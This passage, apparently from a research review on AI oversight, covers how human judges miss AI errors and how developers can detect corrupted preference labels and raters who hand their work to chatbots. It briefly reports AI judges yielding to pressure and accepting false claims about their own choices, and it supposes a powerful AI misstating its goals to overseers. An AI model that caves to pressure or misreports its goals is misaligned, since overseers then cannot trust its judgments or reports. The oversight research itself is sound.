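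The match doesn't prove that people used the rule, because hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The rule also can't explain the story task, where the number of messages made no difference and hardly anyone could know the answers in advance. There, participants checked the model's answers by asking it for quotations and looking them up in the text.

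When people do use the rule, it works only as long as they can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose a newer model answers 90% of the exam questions correctly, including every question that people can answer themselves. People who follow the rule will also score 90% and catch none of the model's mistakes. An experimenter who compared this with their unaided score of 57% would see a large improvement, even though the people had added nothing. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare oversight methods with accepting all of the model's answers.

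### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues removed most of the knowledge that participants might have and the model might lack by asking about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions and discussed them with GPT-3.5. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

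People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, which was worse than the 75% that GPT-3.5 scored alone. In the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 conversations (37.5%) about questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, below the 50% expected from guessing. Given their overall score, they must have been right about 82% of the time when GPT-3.5 had been right.

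Even the 72 successes overstate how often people caught a mistake. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 had other explanations, such as participants apparently picking the right option by accident. In the remaining 40, about 21% of the 192, people either noticed that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Neither method would help much against a model that is consistently wrong.

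Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two options before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but their overall score (73% versus 69%) was not significantly higher.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after searching the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

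The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also did about equally well when GPT-4 was wrong. One reason the lists didn't help may be that, according to experts, only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have got 36 questions right, or 75%. Participants without the lists averaged about 35.5, so they rejected about one correct answer for every mistake they corrected.

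Another ten people searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to prove much, but it raises the possibility that seeing the AI's answer first holds back people who would do very well without it.

### Research that made wrong answers look better

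Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. In a second wave of the experiment, participants received $15 for every correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

Many participants' written explanations show that they looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and took this as confirmation. One who hadn't understood the legal sources wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

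A judge can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer, because wrong answers sometimes have real evidence in their favour. But confidence shouldn't rise on average over many wrong answers. Suppose a search finds support for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Finding support should multiply the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Finding none should divide the odds by 4, because the search finds no support for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When the answer is wrong, the odds therefore rise by half in 60% of searches and fall to a quarter of their previous value in the other 40%. Their geometric mean change is a fall of about 27%.

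A judge who counts supporting evidence but ignores searches that found none will become more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Another possible cause is that the web was misleading on these 12 questions in particular, which could have fooled a careful reader too.

Recchia and colleagues point out that they tested only simple forms of help, on people without expertise, and that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods. Rahman et al. had more success with debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Their participants judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have firm opinions. Debate between AIs improved accuracy by 4–10% compared with a single AI adviser, and it helped both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics who started out wrong.

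### Showing people the evidence but not the verdict

Participants in the main confirmation-bias experiment read the AI's verdict before they looked for evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested in *Human-AI Complementarity* whether people judge better when they see the evidence but not the verdict. Raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. High-quality human raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences, so the experiments could measure how far ordinary raters fell short of better ones, but could not detect mistakes that both groups made.

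An AI rater also checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, while a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%.

People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised the overall score to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked about as well as any other on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

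They then tried to make people better still on those 280 sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. The AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was supposed to help, so its advice could easily have done harm. Nine groups each saw a different selection, and a tenth worked without help. The main results were:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
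|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| One argument for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The full explanation with a verdict helped most when the AI was right, but it also caused over-reliance (people trusted the AI when they shouldn't have), which offset much of the benefit. Only search results with quotations clearly raised accuracy overall. When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings made with this help and took a majority vote, people were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3% on the whole set.

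In a later round, when the raters were more practised and better at the task, quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. An error rate measured on one group of raters may therefore be out of date a few months later, even if the raters and the task stay the same.

### Hits, false alarms and the urge to accept

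A judge may accept wrong answers because they can't tell them from right ones, or because they are too willing to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two causes. It needs two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate two measures from them:

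d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′, is the judge's discrimination, and is 0 when the judge can't tell right from wrong at all. The second, c, is the judge's tilt, which is negative for a judge who leans towards accepting and positive for one who leans towards rejecting.

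The table compares three invented judges with two groups of real people. The accuracy column assumes that 75% of the AI's answers are right.

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: some discrimination, no tilt | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 69% |
| B: same discrimination, tilts towards accepting | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 78% |
| C: no discrimination, tilts towards accepting | 90% | 90% | 0.0 | −1.3 | 70% |
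| People who discussed questions with GPT-3.5 | 82% | 63% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 71% |
| People who disagreed with an AI adviser | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

Judge B is more accurate than Judge A only because most of the AI's answers are right. B catches 31% of the wrong answers, while A catches 69%. Even Judge C, who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, scores slightly higher than A. Developers who choose or pay judges by accuracy alone could therefore end up with judges who often approve wrong answers.

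The people who discussed questions with GPT-3.5 discriminated poorly and also leaned towards accepting. Their real discrimination was probably even lower than 0.6, because GPT-3.5 sometimes corrected itself during the conversation.

The last row comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The row covers only cases where a person disagreed with the AI. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they tended to reject the AI's answer. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, but people's final answers were right in only about 52%.

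The two real groups lean in opposite directions, perhaps because they differed in how much they knew. Most of the people in the last row had some basis for their own opinion and kept to it, while those who talked to GPT-3.5 began with little more than a guess. A correction that suits one group, such as urging people to trust the AI less, would make the other group's judgments worse.

How developers present an AI's advice can also change a judge's tilt without affecting accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation. All groups were about equally accurate, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was there than people who worked alone. Seeing only the evidence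 had no such effect. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was there, but recommendations changed their tilt just as much. All groups still leaned towards saying the theme was absent.

One way to avoid the effect is to hide the AI's answer from the judge. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI answer separately, with a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, deciding whenever they disagree. On all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, the gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who were shown the advice rejected it 80% of the time. Showing the advice might therefore be better for an overseer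 whose main job is to catch an AI's mistakes, even though it is less accurate overall.

A low d′ shows that a judge discriminates poorly, but not why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that people can miss a warning sign because the display is badly designed, they have too little time, or they lack attention, motivation or training. Researchers can test whether missing context is the cause by supplying it and measuring d′ again, much as the story task compares hurried readers with unhurried ones.

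### Questions without an answer key

Every measure in these experiments needs an answer key, and the questions that amplification is meant for don't have one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that each AI output has a true quality that people could know in theory. That assumption may not hold for questions about values. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists contested values among the main obstacles to human supervision.

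AISI suggests some remedies that don't need an answer key, such as giving more weight to ratings that people are confident in, combining the ratings of several people, or letting raters discuss a case first. Weighting by confidence is risky, though. Participants in the confirmation-bias experiment became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, so this weighting would have given those answers more influence. Combining ratings helped in the Google DeepMind experiments, but it wouldn't remove errors that raters share. Without known answers, developers can't check whether either remedy has worked.

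Recchia and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on increasingly difficult questions and with increasingly capable models, to see whether the methods keep working. Suppose judges accept 20% of wrong answers on easy questions, 30% on harder ones and 40% on the hardest that experts can still mark. Developers might then expect about 50% on the next level, where there is no answer key. This estimate is more informative than a single average, but it assumes that the trend continues. The error rate could easily rise faster once even experts can no longer follow the argument.

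They also suggest that researchers deliberately create the bias they are worried about by showing judges the AI's usual answer before the test begins. Someone deciding whether a powerful AI is telling the truth about its goals will probably already expect a particular answer, because the AI is so often right about other things. A method that works only on judges with no expectations would fail there.

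Running such tests with simulated judges would be cheaper, but they may not make the same mistakes as humans. In Rahman et al.'s study, AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges, so a developer who relied on the simulations would have underestimated human error.

A judge may reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, and checking the verdict against an answer key won't reveal this. For example, a judge might reject a faulty proof because of a step that is correct, and such a judge is unlikely to do well on harder proofs. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and experts identified the errors in the faulty ones. Researchers can use these solutions to check whether a judge found the real error. One set contains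 arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it.

Planted errors of this kind could also help test people who judge AI systems that are rarely wrong. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so judges had plenty of mistakes to find. If an AI is wrong once in 100 answers, a judge who accepts everything scores 99%. AISI also expects people to struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they check is fine. Developers could mix known errors into the judge's ordinary work and count how many the judge catches. The result would apply to errors that resemble the planted ones, and experts can only plant errors they know how to recognise.

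## Testing collected human ratings for corruption

Asking raters to explain their choices may do little to show a developer which finished preference labels to trust. A 2026 experiment suggests that few tired or careless raters would spot their mistakes on a second look, because most people don't object even when the choice they are explaining isn't the one they made.

### Reasons for a choice they didn't make

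Choice blindness means failing to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another, often while giving reasons for the replacement. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between two faces and noticed only 13% of the secret swaps at the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with the kind of ratings developers use to train AI. Fifty people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected.

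Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One had picked a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

| What participants wrote after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| An objection that this wasn't their choice | 9% |
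| Reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the response on the page | 21% |
| Vague praise that fitted either | 35.5% |

The 21%, rather than the full 91% who didn't object, are therefore the clearest evidence of people defending the wrong response. Those who described their original choice may have remembered it and not reread the page. Nine participants noticed the swap but didn't object, and described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

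The experiment compares each person with themselves a few seconds earlier, so it needs no answer key. It suggests that most raters would not report a software error that swapped labels in a database, though it doesn't show that their original choices were bad. Wu mentions a real case, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. People found it only by manual inspection, months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

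A few objections can still be informative. If raters object to 9% of swapped labels and never to correct ones, nine objections in 100 labels would suggest that all 100 were swapped.

Wu also tested 15 AI models that might replace human raters. Each model picked one of two responses and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly thanked it for picking the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Being able to read their earlier explanation helped some models reject the claim. One model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier answer was only a letter.

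The models did much worse under pressure. The typical model switched its choice about 91% of the time when the experimenter described that choice correctly but urged it to reconsider. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore introduce a different weakness.

### Swapped labels in a reward model

A reward model gives every response a score r. For each pair in which people preferred response w to response l, training tries to reduce

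−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores, called the margin, into a probability. The loss gets smaller as the model gets better at predicting people's choices.

Several proofs limit how much damage corrupted labels can do to a learner. Wu measured the damage directly by training reward models on 160,800 pairs from a public dataset, after swapping some of the labels at random. The test was whether each model gave the higher score to the preferred response in 8,552 other pairs, whose labels Wu left alone. For the smaller of two types of model, accuracy fell as follows:

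| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

When half of the labels are swapped, they contain no information and the model does no better than chance. With fewer swapped, accuracy hardly changes, but the margin shrinks quickly. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

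Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. If 10% of labels are swapped, A wins 82% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and if 30% are swapped, A wins 66%. A model that learns these figures still ranks A above B, but the margin between their scores shrinks. The margin that fits the data best is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, which falls from 2.2 with no swaps to 1.5 with 10% swapped and 0.7 with 30% swapped.

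When data is limited, smaller margins let irrelevant features determine which response the model ranks higher in close cases, although they wouldn't change the ranking with unlimited data. The model trained with half of its labels swapped tended to give longer responses higher scores, as tired raters also tend to do.

Accuracy also does not reflect changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the model's predicted winner changed in 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels would probably have changed some of these predictions too.

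Wu then used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on unswapped labels. When half the labels were swapped, the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted model's score for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only that score would think the method was working.

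Random label swaps may understate the effect of real corruption. Swapping 30% of labels at random changed the winner in about 20% of test pairs, but swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed it in 40%. Tired or hurried raters probably make most of their mistakes on these close pairs.

### Comparing with labels known to be clean

Wu calls this a detection gap, because the corruption is detectable but the usual accuracy measure barely reflects it. A statistical comparison of five models trained on swapped labels with five trained on the originals clearly detected even 10% corruption. Comparing one model of each kind detected 10% corruption in 64% of attempts, and corruption of 20% or more every time.

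Both comparisons need labels that the developer already knows are clean. The developer could collect these from rested raters under close supervision and compare later batches with them. A difference could come from corruption, but it could also come from harder questions or different raters.

The reference set may also be a poor substitute for the idealised overseer. In the dataset Wu started from, raters and researchers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, and Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong. The comparisons could detect the swaps Wu added, but not these earlier errors, because they were in both sets.

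### A score of 38 out of 50

Developers more often check the raters themselves, by mixing questions with known answers into their ordinary work. Suppose a rater normally gets 90% of these right but scores 38 out of 50 today. The expected score is 45, and the standard deviation, which measures how far scores usually vary by chance, is

√(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.1

The score is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations below the expected score. An exact calculation gives a 0.3% chance of scoring 38 or less on an ordinary day.

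When the check flags a session, the chance that something is wrong can be well below 99.7%. Suppose raters have a bad day 1% of the time, and their accuracy then falls to 75%. They would score 38 or less on about 62% of their bad days. In 10,000 sessions, the check would flag about 62 of the 100 bad days and 32 ordinary ones, so about a third of its alarms would be false. If accuracy fell only to 85%, the check would catch 6% of the bad days.

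The order of the mistakes can suggest a cause. If the rater got 24 of the first 25 questions right and only 14 of the last 25, tiredness is a good explanation. If the 12 mistakes were spread at random, 11 or more would fall in the second half in only about 1 in 1,000 sessions. The developer should also look at how other raters did on the same questions. If everyone did badly, the questions may have been unusually hard, or the answer key may be wrong.

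The answer key for subjective test questions often comes from earlier raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took four test questions from examples on which people had agreed strongly in an earlier round. Such questions are good for finding raters who don't understand the task. But if the earlier raters had all made the same mistake, the key would contain it, and a new rater who answered correctly would be marked wrong.

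Strict checking can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) discarded the work of 23 of its 41 online workers because of inattention or poor quality, but still had to pay all 41. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

### Repeated questions and tired raters

Asking raters the same question twice checks their consistency without requiring a known correct answer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, partly by whether they found the writing annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 passages twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 of them, and the other for 67.

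Asking a rater the same question twice is a good way to measure random slips, but it doesn't reveal a fixed prejudice. A rater who slips at random on 10% of yes-or-no questions will give matching answers about 82% of the time.

The same two people labelled their passages in two batches, on different days. In one group of papers, one rater found 5.6% of passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, although the rate was steady within each batch. The passages were in random order, so their content is unlikely to explain the increase. The rater's standard may have changed between the two days, which a check within a single session would have missed.

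*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on fatigue. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement among the three fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also began to give the same label many times in a row, which is a common sign of labelling without paying attention.

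The students' speed was a poor guide to their agreement. They sped up mostly early on, while agreement was still high, and their speed had already levelled off when agreement fell sharply. Tweets that all three agreed on took about as long as tweets they differed on.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines, when the students spread their work over more days.

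Fatigue could explain these results, but so could academic pressure or standards that drifted over time. Students who worked at the same time may also have talked to each other, although they were supposed to work independently. If they did, the high early agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, a distinction that Abdulmumin and colleagues consider ambiguous in Setswana political comment.

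### Estimating errors from agreement

Developers can also estimate how accurate each rater is by measuring how often raters agree. Doctors face a similar problem when several of them record a patient's condition and nobody knows which record is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method that is still in common use:

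1. Guess the correct answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

A small case shows why agreement contains enough information. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, make independent errors, and are equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no. Let a₁ be the accuracy of rater 1, and let A₁₂ be how often raters 1 and 2 agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

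A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which is the same as 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). Combining the equations for all three pairs gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Assuming the raters do better than chance, 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8, so rater 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. Two raters wouldn't be enough, because 74% agreement could mean accuracies of 90% and 80%, or about 85% each. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the general condition as three or more informative raters with independent errors.

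The Dawid–Skene method can do better than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with 12 raters, two of them adversarial. All 12 missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the correct labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%.

The calculation fails if the raters share errors. Suppose the same three raters also have a common prejudice that makes all of them wrong on 10% of questions, while they answer the rest as before. Because they agree on every question affected by the prejudice, the formula treats it as a sign of skill:

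| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| Estimate from agreement | 90% | 83% | 74% |

*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that the assumption of independence is reasonable for slips but not for biases related to the content, so a developer who worries about prejudice can't rely on it.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that methods which assume judges are independent can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. Modelling the links between judges can help. For example, if judges vote together when the right answer is yes but split when it is no, the amount of agreement helps identify the answer. Modelling these links improved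 results for AI judges on three real tasks, but it relies on patterns in the votes, so it can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Raters who use the same chatbot share its errors. They also record the chatbot's preferences instead of their own, which seriously compromises the ratings if the developer wants to know what people think.

Estimates of how many crowd workers use chatbots for their tasks vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) put the figure at 33–46% for a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in 2025. They suspected chatbot use by 8% of people on Prolific (4 out of 50) and 83.7% on MTurk (41 out of 49).

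A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found much less. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. A political scientist who had shown that AI can infiltrate surveys objected that outsiders can't check the detector.

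Xu and Malkin counted people who copied questions out and pasted answers in, or who admitted using a chatbot, while the Prolific study mainly tested for AI systems that complete surveys on their own. Neither estimate applies directly to people who rate AI for a living.

The newest evidence about those raters is mostly testimony. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI's contractors had dismissed several workers for using AI. One worker said this happened all the time. Another, who had rated models for various AI companies, admitted choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Questions with known answers should expose such a rater quickly, unless the rater can recognise them.

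Written answers leave some clues. Xu and Malkin compared the people they suspected with everyone else:

| | Suspected chatbot users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the survey | 607 seconds | 372 seconds |
| Passed a reading-comprehension question | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Used more than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41.3% | 5.9% |
| Wanted to have dinner with a scientist | 16 of 46 | 1 of 153 |

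The suspects seemed slower, though the difference could be chance. If they were slower, that would be a problem for researchers who look for unusually fast answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers online. Of these, 44 had noticed chatbot answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusual speed as a sign. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work.

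The strength of a clue also depends on how common chatbot use is. If 8% of people use a chatbot, only about 38% of those who give a long answer about the red ball will be chatbot users. If 83.7% do, the figure is about 97%. These figures depend on Xu and Malkin having suspected the right people, which they could not confirm. Workers can also hide the clues. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises interviews in which one worker said that only the most careless get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual style.

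A preference label is a single click, so it has no writing style to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for information in a rater's answers that a chatbot couldn't have supplied. The developer asks a chatbot the same questions and groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the developer measures how often two raters agree on the same question and subtracts how often their answers match on two different questions.

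Suppose that, on questions where the chatbot prefers response A, two honest raters each choose A 70% of the time and agree with each other 80% of the time. Their answers to two different questions would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the chatbot always chooses A and so matches an honest rater 70% of the time, whether their answers are to the same question or different ones. The copier's score is therefore 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

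On a real set of preference labels with simulated cheats, an honest rater scored higher than a cheat about 85% of the time. The figure for the Dawid–Skene method was only 68%, and it fell as more cheats copied the same chatbot. But 85% is too low to justify dismissing raters automatically. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches half of the cheats also catches about 7% of honest raters. Among 1,000 raters, 100 of them cheats, it would flag 50 cheats and 64 honest raters. The test also used the same chatbot as the cheats, and a developer would have to guess which one that was.

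An AI judge that screens feedback could discard some of the most useful parts. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, examined pairs of revised answers in which only one fixed a problem that a real user had pointed out. The AI judge preferred the answer with the fix in only 34% to 54% of cases. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model also decided which answers contained the fix, and it often disagreed with human checkers on these conversations. In a cleaner test with deliberately planted errors, the judge was right in 55% to 81% of cases.

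### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking raters to justify their labels | A small share of swapped labels | Most swapped labels, and prejudice |
| Comparing reward models | A change from a trusted set of labels | Errors already in the trusted set |
| Questions with known answers | Carelessness, ignorance and crude sabotage | Small falls in accuracy, and errors in the key |
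| Repeated questions | Random slips and changes from day to day | Fixed prejudices |
| Accuracy over a session | Tiredness that builds up | Tiredness from the start |
| Response times | People who click without reading | Much fatigue and chatbot use |
| Agreement models | Individual unreliable raters | Errors that most raters share |
| Comparison with a chatbot's answers | Raters who copy that chatbot | Raters who copy a very different one |

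Most of these checks find independent errors or individual bad raters. When the whole group and the answer key share a mistake, these checks can favour less accurate raters. Suppose the key is wrong on 8 of 50 test questions, and nearly all raters make the same 8 mistakes. A rater who makes only those mistakes scores 50. A rater who answers every question correctly scores 42 and disagrees with most colleagues on those 8 questions, including when they are repeated. A developer who keeps only raters with at least 45 points will dismiss the more accurate rater.
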